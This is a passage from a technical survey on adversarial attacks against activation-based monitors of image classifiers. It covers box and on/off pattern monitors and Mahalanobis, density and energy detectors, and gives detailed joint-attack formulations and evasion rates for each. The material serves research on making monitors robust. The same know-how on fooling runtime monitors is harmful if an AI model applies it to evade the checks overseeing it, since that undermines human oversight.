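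*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) reports similar results from matching last-hidden-layer activations in two other types of network. For networks with ordinary training, the altered images looked almost identical to the source, even though the search did not limit the size of the change. For adversarially trained networks, the altered images contained parts that clearly came from the guide, such as the fins and texture of a fish.

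Researchers in human vision call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look the same, and they have extended the term to images that produce the same activations in a network. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts experiments from 2023 in which Feather and colleagues asked people to classify such images. People did little better than chance on metamers that matched a network's late-layer activations. Adversarial training helped more than any other remedy, but it did not close the gap between the networks and human perception.

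Another possible defence is to monitor several networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that images matching the late layers of a single network were unrecognisable, while images matching several networks together could look natural. This suggests that many of the image changes that barely affect a network's activations are specific to that network. Sabour and colleagues got a similar result when they tested their altered images on other networks, which misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class. An image altered to match activations in one network may therefore fail to get past a monitor on another, though an attacker who knows both networks can try to match both.

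Adversarial training can also make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the simple example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Most small changes then have no effect, so the classifier resists ordinary attacks. But a "1" and a "4" that look completely different to a person can also become the same image, for instance if the extra strokes of the 4 are grey with values below 0.5, and every later activation is then identical.

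They also altered MNIST digits by up to 0.3 per pixel to make people see a different digit, and succeeded in 21% of cases. Networks trained to resist small changes gave the same new label as people on less than 5% of these successful images. These images don't meet the earlier definition of accepted adversarial inputs, because the person's label changes. But if the activations barely move, as in the black-and-white example, the network is wrong and its activations give a monitor no basis for a warning.

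### Near copies at the edge of an abstraction

A box monitor can reject even a very close copy, because it warns if any single neuron leaves its range, while the Euclidean distance in Sabour's formula combines the errors of all neurons. If the guide's activation on each neuron i lies within the range and at least mᵢ from both ends, the monitor is certain to accept a copy whose error on each neuron i is at most mᵢ.

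Some training images have no such margin because they set the ends of the ranges. In a tight box, at least one training image reaches the upper limit of each neuron. (A lower limit of zero cannot cause a warning, since no activation after ReLU is negative.) With d neurons and n training images in the box, the average image reaches at least d/n upper limits. For a 40-neuron MNIST layer and about 6,000 images of a digit, d/n is less than 0.01, so an attacker can easily find guides that reach none. For a layer of 4,096 neurons and 1,000 images in the class, d/n is about four, and a copy that exceeds any of those limits even slightly triggers a warning.

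The attacker can avoid the edge of the box by targeting the average of several guides' activation vectors instead of a single guide's. If the vectors all lie in the same box, so does their average, and it is usually farther from the edges.

An on/off pattern changes whenever an activation crosses zero, even by a negligible distance. If a neuron is off in the guide and has an activation of 0.001 in the copy, the difference uses up one unit of the tolerance γ. Sabour and colleagues found that feature matching replaced most of the active neurons in CaffeNet's last hidden layer, with the source and the altered image sharing only 12% of the neurons that were active in either, compared with 39% for an ordinary attack on the label. They did not measure the overlap with the guide, which would determine whether a pattern monitor accepts the copy. In theory, two different inputs can have exactly the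 same pattern. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) describes an algorithm that searches for two inputs that differ in a chosen number of positions and both turn on every neuron of a one-layer network. Its inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, not images.

The experiment that comes closest to testing the whole argument is an attack on OpenMax, which replaces a classifier's final step. For each class, OpenMax stores the average activations of the training images that were classified correctly. It compares a new image's activations with these averages and can label the image "unknown". Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) attacked it in *Adversarial Robustness: Softmax versus Openmax*, using GoogLeNet and 12 starting images (eight photographs and four meaningless patterns). They tried to alter each image so that it would be classified as each of the other ImageNet classes.

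They first aimed for an artificial target, with an activation of 100 for the desired class and −100 for all the others. For the eight photographs, this worked for between 64.5% and 91% of the classes. Aiming for the stored class averages instead worked for between 97.2% and 100%, with changes that were still almost invisible. With these targets, OpenMax was not significantly harder to fool than the standard final step over all 12 images (p = 0.741). Although a class average is not a training image, the same reasoning applies, because the detector accepts activations that resemble its own record.

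OpenMax correctly classified the original photograph as a stingray with 92.2% confidence, but classified the altered version as a goldfish with only 28.9%. The search stopped as soon as the label changed, so a confidence threshold would have caught this image, but an attacker who knew about the threshold could have continued the search.

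## Experiments on box monitors

Researchers have rarely measured how often a working box monitor accepts adversarial images. Only Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar have devoted a study to the question, in which they attacked the design of Henzinger and colleagues on small networks. Further evidence comes from general monitor benchmarks and from a group that attacked its own variant of the box monitor.

### Attacks as minimisation problems

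Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar treat an attack as a search for the smallest change that gets a chosen verdict from the monitor. Let M(x′) be 1 if the monitor accepts the network's prediction for x′, and 0 if it rejects it. The false-alarm attack starts from an image x that the monitor accepts and looks for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖, subject to M(x′) = 0 and f(x′) = f(x).

The acceptance attack starts from an image that the monitor rejects. It has the same form, except that the first constraint becomes M(x′) = 1.

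They measure the change by its L2 size or its L1 size, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. The absolute value has a kink at zero that many solvers handle badly. They avoid this kink by introducing a variable zᵢ for each pixel i, requiring zᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ − xᵢ and zᵢ ≥ xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and minimising the sum of the zᵢ. At the minimum, each zᵢ equals the absolute change to its pixel.

False alarms should be easier to cause than false acceptances. If each class has one box, an attacker can cause a false alarm by pushing a single watched neuron out of its range, but a false acceptance requires every watched neuron to be in range at once. Tighter boxes make false acceptances harder to cause but false alarms easier, because they put ordinary images closer to an edge.

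Neither attack changes the network's prediction. For attacks that turn a correct prediction into a wrong one that the monitor accepts, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar state a third problem, with the constraints f(x′) ≠ f(x) and M(x′) = 1. In their experiments, a standard attack first fooled the classifier, and a second search then altered the image further to make the monitor accept it.

### The solver comparison

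They first tried the false-alarm and acceptance attacks, each with both measures of size, using four general-purpose solvers from SciPy, a Python library. The targets were two toy networks and two MNIST classifiers. One classifier had learned only two of the ten digits and the other only three, so the remaining digits counted as novel. For each network, they started from 20 random inputs and counted how often the solver found a solution.

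Two of the solvers, SLSQP and COBYLA, search close to the starting point, and both failed on the MNIST classifiers. The other two, differential evolution and SHGO, search much more widely and did far better. Differential evolution found more solutions than SHGO in some cases, but its images were so noisy that a person would notice the attack. SHGO kept the original digit recognisable and took only a few minutes, while most of the solvers ran for 10 to 15 hours. It also triggered false alarms in a monitor for a classifier trained on all ten digits.

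Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar attribute the failure of the local solvers to the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, but the form of the constraint probably contributed too. M is either 0 or 1, so a small change to the image usually leaves M unchanged and gives a local solver no direction towards the box. An attacker who knows the box can instead measure how far each neuron's value lies outside its range, a distance that does respond to small changes in the image. The failure of SLSQP and COBYLA is therefore weak evidence that the monitor is robust.

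The success rates are also rough estimates because they come from only 20 starting points. Even failure from all 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

### Standard attacks on 100 digits

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar next tested the monitor against attacks that don't take it into account. They used a classifier trained on all ten digits and a monitor with one box per class and no enlargement. They ran several ready-made attacks on 100 MNIST images. For each attack, they counted the images that changed the network's prediction and then how many of those the monitor accepted.

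The box monitor accepted most of the images that had fooled the classifier. The attacks did not take the monitor into account, so they were not designed to move the activations towards the wrong class's box.

Monitors with two or three clusters per class caught more of the adversarial images than monitors with one. Enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.1 or 0.25 let more of the images through. Both effects are in the direction expected from the geometry. The enlargement result matters in practice because 0.1 is close to the factor that Henzinger and colleagues needed to remove all false alarms in one of their MNIST tests.

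The size of these effects is uncertain. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar show the counts for the individual attacks only in a chart, and describe the effects of clustering and enlargement in words. A rate of 80% measured on 100 images has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points, and the margin is wider here because the rate covers only the images that fooled the classifier. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar also do not report how many ordinary digits the monitor rejected at each setting, so the number of false alarms the extra clusters add is unknown.

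### A second search with 100% acceptance

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar also tried to make the monitor accept adversarial images that had triggered a warning. They altered 300 MNIST images with FGSM, the one-step attack described earlier, and then used SHGO to run the L1 acceptance attack on the altered images. They report that the attack succeeded on all 300.

To get this result, however, they dropped the requirement that the final prediction differ from the original one, so the monitor's acceptance of all 300 images does not show that the network still misread them. The search could have succeeded by partly undoing the FGSM attack, because the original digit is close by and the monitor will usually accept it with its correct label.

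The acceptance attack as first stated would have prevented this, because it requires the prediction to stay the same as at the starting point, here the FGSM image. If that constraint still applied, the network still misclassified every image that FGSM had caused it to misclassify. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar do not say whether it applied, or how many of the 300 final images the network got wrong. The experiment shows that a second search can reliably gain the monitor's acceptance, but it does not give a success rate for fooling the classifier and the monitor together.

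### A joint attack on a more tolerant monitor

*Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis* (Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo, 2021) gives a clearer measurement of a joint attack, using a related design. For each class, its monitor records the lowest and highest value of every watched neuron, exactly as a box with one cluster does. It uses only training images that the network classifies correctly with a score above 0.9. The monitor watches about 15,000 neurons across three layers, so even a good image is likely to push a few of them out of range. It therefore counts these neurons and rejects the prediction only if the count exceeds a threshold for the predicted class.

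In the worked example, which uses only the first block of layers, an ordinary "8" puts two neurons out of range, while an adversarial image that the network classifies as a "6" puts 63 out of range. A strict box monitor would reject both images. With a threshold of 10, the tolerant monitor rejects only the adversarial one.

This monitor caught between 96.8% and 100% of the images from standard attacks on MNIST, with false alarms on 0.9% of ordinary digits. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, it caught between 81.3% and 98.6%, with false alarms on 11%. These results look much better than those of Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar, but the test was easier. Rossolini and colleagues set the thresholds using adversarial images from the same attacks, and they tested only ordinary images that the network had classified correctly with a score above 0.9. The monitor also caught every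 image with an adversarial patch, a small area that the attacker may change freely, although the calibration had included no patches.

The choice of layers probably explains more of the difference. Detection became very poor when Rossolini and colleagues did not monitor the first of the three layers. Early activations were also the hardest to copy in the feature-matching experiments, but designers of box monitors usually monitor layers near the output.

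They then attacked the monitor with full knowledge of its ranges. For a neuron with activation vⱼ and recorded range from lⱼ to uⱼ, they define a penalty

ReLU(vⱼ − uⱼ) + ReLU(lⱼ − vⱼ),

which is zero inside the range and grows with the distance outside it. Each step of the attack moves the pixels in a direction that raises the classifier's error and lowers the sum of the penalties over all the neurons. A weight γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. At γ = 0 the attack ignores the monitor. At γ = 1 it ignores the classifier, and it produced no adversarial images at all. No pixel could change by more than 0.1.

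The table shows the share of adversarial images that the monitor caught before and after recalibration. To recalibrate the thresholds, Rossolini and colleagues added 800 images from the joint attack to the calibration data.

| Weight γ | MNIST | MNIST, recalibrated | Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25 | 77.9% | 94.9% | 88.1% | 93.5% |
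| 0.5 | 75.6% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| 0.75 | 74.9% | 92.5% | 87.4% | 93.1% |

On MNIST, the monitor missed 25.1% of attacks designed to take it into account, compared with 1.6% of attacks that were not. Recalibration reversed most of this increase and only slightly raised the false alarm rate on ordinary digits, from 0.9% to 1.4%.

The recalibrated figures are probably too favourable to the monitor, because the attacker did not adapt to the new thresholds. The original attack was also not especially strong. It minimises the total distance outside the ranges, while the monitor counts how many neurons are outside, however slightly. As written, the formula also uses the ranges for the image's original class, but the monitor checks those for the class the network predicts for the altered image. An attack that used the predicted class's ranges should do better. Raising the limit on changes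 above 0.1 might also help the attack; experiments on MNIST often allow up to 0.3.

Rossolini and colleagues also tried dividing each range into 16 or 32 parts and treating values in rarely visited parts as suspicious. This did not help against the joint attack. At γ = 0.75 on MNIST, the 32-part version caught 74.2% and the 16-part version caught 68.7%, and both raised more false alarms than the plain ranges.

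### Monitors that reject almost everything

A high catch rate is of little use if the monitor also rejects most ordinary images. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested a box monitor on streams that mixed ordinary images with FGSM images. The classifier was LeNet, a small, old design. On CIFAR-10, the monitor missed only 16% of the FGSM images but flagged 92% of the ordinary ones. On the German traffic signs, it flagged almost every image.

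Ferreira and colleagues summarise such results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four possible outcomes. Let TP be the number of attacked images that the monitor flags and FN the number it misses, and let FP be the number of ordinary images it flags and TN the number it accepts. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is 1 if the monitor is always right, −1 if it is always wrong, and about 0 if its warnings are unrelated to the attacks. When one kind of image is more common, a monitor can raise its accuracy by always giving the same answer, but this does not raise its score on this measure.

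The published CIFAR-10 rates imply that about a third of the images in the stream were attacked. Out of 100 images, about 33 were attacked, and the monitor flagged 28 of them and missed 5. It flagged 62 of the 67 ordinary images and accepted the other 5. These rounded numbers give a coefficient of −0.12, close to the −0.13 that Ferreira and colleagues report. The coefficient is negative because the monitor flagged a larger share of the ordinary images than of the attacked ones, so a warning was slight evidence that an image had not been attacked. For the traffic signs, the coefficient was −0.01.

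These results do not contradict those of Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar. A loose monitor accepts most images and a very tight one rejects most, whether or not the images have been attacked, so neither separates attacked images from clean ones well.

The benchmark has weaknesses. Ferreira and colleagues count every FGSM image as an attack to be caught, whether or not it fooled the classifier, so the 16% is not the rate of accepted wrong predictions. Unlike the original design, their monitor compresses the activations to two numbers and draws boxes in two dimensions. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic signs varied from 61% to 100% between tests, even though these images always came from the same collection, which suggests that the settings or the samples changed.

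The monitor's best settings on ordinary traffic signs were three clusters, an enlargement of 0.1 and a more elaborate method of compression. Even with these settings, adding the monitor made the system worse at classifying those signs. The coefficient fell from 0.96 to 0.64 because the monitor rejected many correct answers.

### Results from Monitizer

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors, including the box monitor. On MNIST, its box monitor flagged 9.05% of ordinary digits and 16.02% of images attacked with FGSM. This independently confirms that a box monitor loose enough to accept most ordinary digits can miss most FGSM images.

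Another monitor did better on both counts, so looser settings are not the whole explanation. The "energy" monitor, which computes a score from the network's outputs for all the classes, flagged about 63% of the FGSM images and only about 3% of ordinary digits. This was still an unaware attack.

The tuning may have put the box monitor at a disadvantage. Azeem and colleagues searched at random for settings that would detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The resulting box monitor detected none of the photographs, so the search evidently did not find good settings. When they tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the box monitor beat three competitors on most kinds of noisy or distorted digits. They could not test it on CIFAR-10 because it ran out of memory.

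The table lists the FGSM results that come with a false-alarm rate. For Rossolini's monitor, it uses the weaker of the study's two FGSM settings.

| Study | Images | Ordinary images flagged | FGSM images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azeem and colleagues | MNIST | 9% | 16% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 84% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Traffic signs | 100% | 100% |
| Rossolini and colleagues | MNIST | 0.9% | 99.8% |
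| Rossolini and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 11% | 85.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the networks, attack sizes and counting rules differ. But only the monitor that checks an early layer and allows a few violations separates attacked images from ordinary ones. It is also the only one whose designers calibrated it on FGSM images.

### Tighter boxes from cleaner training data

Building a box only from the training images that the network classified correctly, as Henzinger and colleagues recommend, tightens it with very little extra work. Guérin and colleagues compared box monitors built this way with monitors built from all the training images. They ran 54 tests on two larger types of network, ResNet and DenseNet, and scored the monitors on detecting the network's errors instead of unusual inputs. A third of the tests used adversarial images, made with FGSM and two stronger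 attacks.

When built from all the training images, the monitor caught 75% of the network's errors on average. Leaving out the misclassified images raised this to 77%, and about 68% of the warnings were justified in both cases. The gain is small but statistically clear, and it required removing very few images. One of the networks, for example, misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. A few outliers can greatly enlarge a box because its edges depend only on the most extreme values.

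The box monitor caught more of the errors than any of the five other monitors but still missed a quarter of them. Guérin and colleagues do not give separate results for the adversarial tests, so the monitor could have done much worse on attacks than this average.

### Untested cases

Nobody seems to have published an attack on the on/off pattern monitor, so its weakness in the 100-pixel example is a prediction that has not been tested directly. Cheng and colleagues searched for images whose activations lie in the empty corners of a box, but they show individual examples and give no success rate. Nobody appears to have tested feature matching against a box monitor either, although the technique is well suited to the task.

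For joint attacks on box monitors, the published measurements come from two groups, and both used greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels.

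## Attacks on a classifier and its detector together

A joint attack searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Researchers have run joint attacks on many detectors that read hidden activations. Most of these detectors compute a score for each image and reject the prediction if the score crosses a threshold. The score usually shifts a little with every small change to the image, so the attacker can use it to find changes that bring the image closer to acceptance.

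### Two ways to combine the goals

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors and combined the two goals in two ways. One is to treat "detected" as an extra class. Suppose the classifier gives each ordinary class i a score Z(x, i), and the detector's score D(x) is positive when it rejects the image and negative when it accepts it. They build a combined classifier G with one more class than the original:

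G(x, i) = Z(x, i) for each ordinary class i,

G(x, detected) = (D(x) + 1) × maxⱼ Z(x, j).

If the highest ordinary score is 8 and D(x) is 0.5, "detected" scores 12, so G outputs "detected". If D(x) is −0.5, "detected" scores 4, so G outputs the ordinary class that scored 8. An attack that makes G output a chosen wrong class therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector at the same time.

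The alternative is to add a penalty for detection to the quantity that the attack minimises. Carlini and Wagner did this for a density detector that Feinman and colleagues had proposed in 2017. For an image that the network puts in class t, the detector estimates how typical the image's activations are of that class:

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖g(x) − g(s)‖₂² / σ²), summed over all images s in Xₜ.

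Here g gives the activations of the last hidden layer, Xₜ is the set of training images of class t, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. (Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, so the most distant training images would count most.) The detector rejects the prediction if this density is below a threshold.

The joint attack starts from an image x, aims for the wrong class t and minimises

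‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)).

- The term ‖x′ − x‖₂² keeps the altered image close to the original.
- The term ℓ(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′, i) − Z(x′, t), −κ) pushes the network towards class t. It falls as t's score overtakes that of its closest rival, and stops falling once t leads by κ.
- The term ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − ε, 0) penalises untypical activations. Carlini and Wagner set ε to the median of −log KDE over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the altered image is more typical than half of them.
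- The constant c weighs these two goals against the size of the change.

Carlini and Wagner ran the search in two stages, first fooling the classifier and then reducing the detection penalty. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar followed the same order when they made a box monitor accept 300 FGSM images. But Carlini and Wagner kept the term ℓ in their formula throughout, which penalizes the image for drifting back towards its correct class.

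### Three detectors that read hidden layers

Three of the ten detectors read hidden layers. When Carlini and Wagner replaced simple attacks such as FGSM with a strong iterative one, all three performed poorly on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade them.

Metzen and colleagues trained a second neural network to detect adversarial images from the classifier's intermediate activations. In Carlini and Wagner's test, this detector read the output of the first block of layers in a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that did not account for the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. The joint attack, which used the extra-class method, defeated the detector completely. Fooling both networks instead of the classifier alone raised the mean L2 size of the change from 0.169 to 0.227, but people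 still could not tell the altered images from the originals.

Li and Li's detector uses principal component analysis to re-express each convolutional layer's activations along the directions in which they vary most. It applies a simple linear classifier to the result at each layer and accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the detector's original detection rate as more than 85%. When Carlini and Wagner tested it with an attack that ignored the detector, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial MNIST digits but also rejected 37% of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 56% and 40%. False alarms accumulated with each stage, and the full cascade rejected 92% of ordinary digits and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so a joint attack would have been pointless. False alarms also accumulate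 in box monitors that require acceptance at several layers, though this does less harm if each layer rarely raises one.

The density detector is the closest of the three to a box monitor, because it compares an image with the recorded activations of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density than its original in 80% of cases, so a rule that rejects low densities would tend to reject the originals first. On MNIST, the detector caught the unaware attack, and the joint attack needed a mean change of 3.81 instead of 2.05, which is large enough for people to begin to notice.

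### How much a detector adds

The table shows how much more the attacker had to change the image because of the detector. The last column converts the joint attack's change into an equal shift of every pixel value, in steps of 1/255 of the brightness range. For comparison, the table also includes two detectors that do not read hidden activations. One is a separate network that takes only the image as input. The other, based on dropout, runs the classifier repeatedly with random neurons switched off and rejects the image if the outputs vary.

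| Detector | Images | Mean L2 change without detector | With joint attack | Equal shift in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-network on hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1 |
| Density at last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 35 |
| Separate network on the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 21 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 34 |

This increase of a third is the same as the one the box monitor forced in the 100-pixel example. An invisible change usually stays invisible when it is made a third larger. The dropout detector did best on CIFAR-10, where it made the attacker change the image about five times as much, but people still could not see the difference. A detector still stops attackers who do not know about it, which may be useful if most attackers are careless.

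The density detector's gain on MNIST disappeared on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner warn against judging any detector on MNIST alone. Their warning also applies to the published joint attacks on box monitors.

### Attackers without the detector's parameters

Keeping the detector secret does not help much if the attacker can build a similar one. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained a sub-network detector on each half, while the attacker kept full access to the classifier. Images made to fool the classifier and get past one detector also got past the other 84% of the time. Aiming for more confident wrong predictions raised this to 98%, but required a 28% larger change to the images.

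For the density detector, the defender had 95% of the training data and the attacker had the remaining 5%. The attacker's own density estimate was good enough for the attack to succeed without changing the input more than before. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), which first appeared in 2013, similarly found that an attacker could evade common classifiers with high probability using a copy learned from a small substitute dataset.

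### Badly balanced joint attacks

A detector can withstand a joint attack simply because the attack is weak. The dropout detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack. After they switched to a more suitable loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain a common reason that joint attacks fail. Many of these attacks minimise a weighted sum, L(x′) + λD(x′), where L is high until the classifier outputs the target class and D is the detector's score. If λ is too small, the search uses up the permitted change on making a wrong prediction more confident while the detector still rejects the image. If λ is too large, the search lowers the detector's score far more than it needs to, but the image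 keeps its correct label. The right weight may also change during a search. The paper's attack works on one goal at a time, lowering L until the classifier outputs the target class and then lowering D. It also removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other goal.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors, two of which read hidden activations. One of these, Dense Layer Analysis, trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers. The other, the Honeypot defence, plants a deliberate weakness in the classifier during training, so that attacks exploit it and produce recognisable activations. The Honeypot's designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time under the same limit on how much an image could be changed, with the detector's threshold set to allow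 5% false alarms. Their attacks made all four detectors worse than random guessing at separating altered images from ordinary ones, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

Rossolini and colleagues also used a fixed weight when they attacked their range monitor, so poor balance may explain part of the monitor's remaining success on MNIST.

The same problem probably affects a more recent result. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a detector that reads activations at four depths of a network, using joint attacks that gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. The detector's area under the ROC curve (AUC) averaged 0.877. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

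The attack with the most steps, 100, was the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.874 for a 20-step attack and 0.836 for single-step FGSM. The attacks differ in other ways too, but more steps should not make a well-balanced joint attack easier to detect. The attacks with more steps may have kept raising the classifier's error after the image had already fooled it.

The experiments also show that such a detector depends closely on its network. When the researchers moved a detector to a different network without retraining it, the AUC fell to 0.299. An engineer who replaces the classifier therefore also has to adapt or rebuild the detector.

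### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for a class:

d(x, c) = (g(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average activation vector of class c. The matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. A difference counts for less in directions where the training activations vary a lot. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class and can combine distances from several layers. Unlike a box, it accounts for relations between neurons. It caught 95.8% of CIFAR-10 images from Carlini and Wagner's attack while rejecting 5% of ordinary images, but the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

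Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, shows how quickly this kind of detector can fail when the attacker knows about it. The setting is unusual. Borji makes large, visible changes that leave the network's correct answer in place while people stop recognising the image. In a pilot with five participants, people identified only 8% of the most heavily altered images. The Mahalanobis detector caught all the altered images in the main CIFAR-10 experiment until Borji added the distance to the attack:

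minimise crossentropy(f(x′), y) + λd(x′), while keeping x′ at least a set distance from x.

The first term preserves the correct label y, and d(x′) is the detector's distance. With λ = 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0% and the network still gave every image its original label. The attack kept the label for at least 99% of images up to λ = 0.02, but for only 11% at λ = 1. The attack also evaded a second detector that Borji had fitted to different data.

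These images are not adversarial inputs in the sense used so far, because they change a person's answer and leave the network's the same. Borji's attacker can also change the image as much as necessary. An attacker limited to small changes has to move the activations from one class to another, which may be harder. The same detector caught 98% of ordinary adversarial images with small changes, but Borji tested those only with an attack that did not take the detector into account.

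Two of Borji's other findings matter for any monitor built from training data. A version of the detector with a separate Σ for each class caught none of the joint attacks when its threshold was set properly. It had earlier caught all of them, but with a threshold that Borji had set on the same images used to fit the detector, and which raised false alarms on 77% of new images. In the other finding, a detector on an earlier layer caught 22% of images when the attack targeted only the last hidden layer, and none when it targeted both layers.

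In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran the missing test, in which small changes to an image make the classifier give a wrong label. They attacked each detector through its own score, limited the change to 8/255 per pixel value, and set thresholds to reject about 5% of ordinary images. They used CIFAR-10, the house numbers in SVHN, and STL-10, which, like CIFAR-10, contains photographs in ten classes. The table shows the share of successful adversarial images that got past each detector.

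| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, diagonal | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic classifier on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Specially trained verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Specially trained verifier, L2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The diagonal Mahalanobis detector treats each neuron separately, as a box monitor does. The energy score did much better than the box monitor in Azeem and colleagues' test, where the attacks did not target the monitor, but it gave almost no protection when the attack targeted both the classifier and the detector.

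The verifier is a second network that uses the image to check the classifier's answer. Its designers trained it on attacks against both networks together, and on CIFAR-10 it lost nearly all of its advantage without this training. Even with it, the verifier missed more than half of the attacks and did not reliably protect against changes measured in L2, partly because of the size of the L2 limit. On the small CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, a change of 8/255 per value has an L2 size of at most 1.74, while the L2 attack could go up to 3.0. At STL-10's original resolution of 96 by 96 pixels, the same per-value limit allows an L2 size of 5.2, so the L2 attack would have been more restricted there.

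### What carries over to boxes and on/off patterns

Box and pattern monitors output only yes or no. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, tried to use this kind of abrupt step as a defence. Their detector sorts each late-layer activation into two or four levels, much as an on/off pattern does, and compares the resulting code with stored codes from ordinary and adversarial images. A small change to the image usually leaves the code unchanged, and the attacker gets almost no gradient when the code is far from all the stored ones.

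Lu and colleagues attacked the classifier together with a smoothed imitation of this detector. Depending on the attack, 7% to 22% of the CIFAR-10 images fooled the classifier and got past the real detector, as did 13% to 45% of the ImageNet images. Rejecting low-confidence predictions as well reduced these ranges to 3% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2% to 23% on ImageNet. They argue that the attacker's problem is intractable because the images that produce a given code can form separate regions. But fooling an ordinary network is also intractable in this formal sense, and attackers routinely do it with approximate searches.

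An approximate search also worked on SafetyNet. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) rebuilt the detector for MNIST because its code was not public. Their attacker could submit images and see the class scores and the detector's output, but not the parameters of either. They trained smooth substitute networks to imitate both, and used them to fool the classifier and the detector on 98 of 100 digits. The mean L2 change was 3.37, which is large for MNIST and not far below the size at which people began to notice the attack on the density detector.

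A box monitor helps an informed attacker more than SafetyNet does. Its verdict has no useful gradient, but the attacker can use the gradient of the penalty from Rossolini and colleagues, which is the total distance outside the ranges. That penalty could replace ℓ₂ in Carlini and Wagner's formula. It is zero inside the box, so the search doesn't try to make the image more acceptable than necessary. If the class has several boxes, the attacker can use the distance to any one of them.

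In principle, an attacker can compute a usable distance for a pattern monitor too, because its on/off patterns come from continuous values. A neuron's value before ReLU shows how far it is from switching. For any stored pattern in the comfort zone that Cheng and colleagues define, the attacker can add up these distances over the neurons whose state differs from that pattern. The monitor tolerates up to γ mismatches, so the attacker can leave out that many neurons.

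The success rates do not carry over so easily, because boxes and distance scores accept different activations. Suppose 40 watched neurons vary independently and roughly follow a normal distribution. The diagonal Mahalanobis score is about 40 for a typical image. If all 40 neurons are two standard deviations from their averages, the score is 160 and the detector rejects the image. A box built from thousands of images accepts it, because each range extends further than that. If one neuron is six standard deviations from its average and the rest are near theirs, the score is about 36. The Mahalanobis detector accepts this image, but the box almost certainly rejects it. An attacker who wants to get into a box therefore has to control every watched neuron, but not very precisely.

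An attacker who lacks the bounds can estimate them from similar data. The estimates will be least reliable at the ends of the ranges. Aiming well inside the estimated box should make up for most of the error, but it requires a somewhat larger change to the image.

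## How hard robust detection is in theory, and how far it has come

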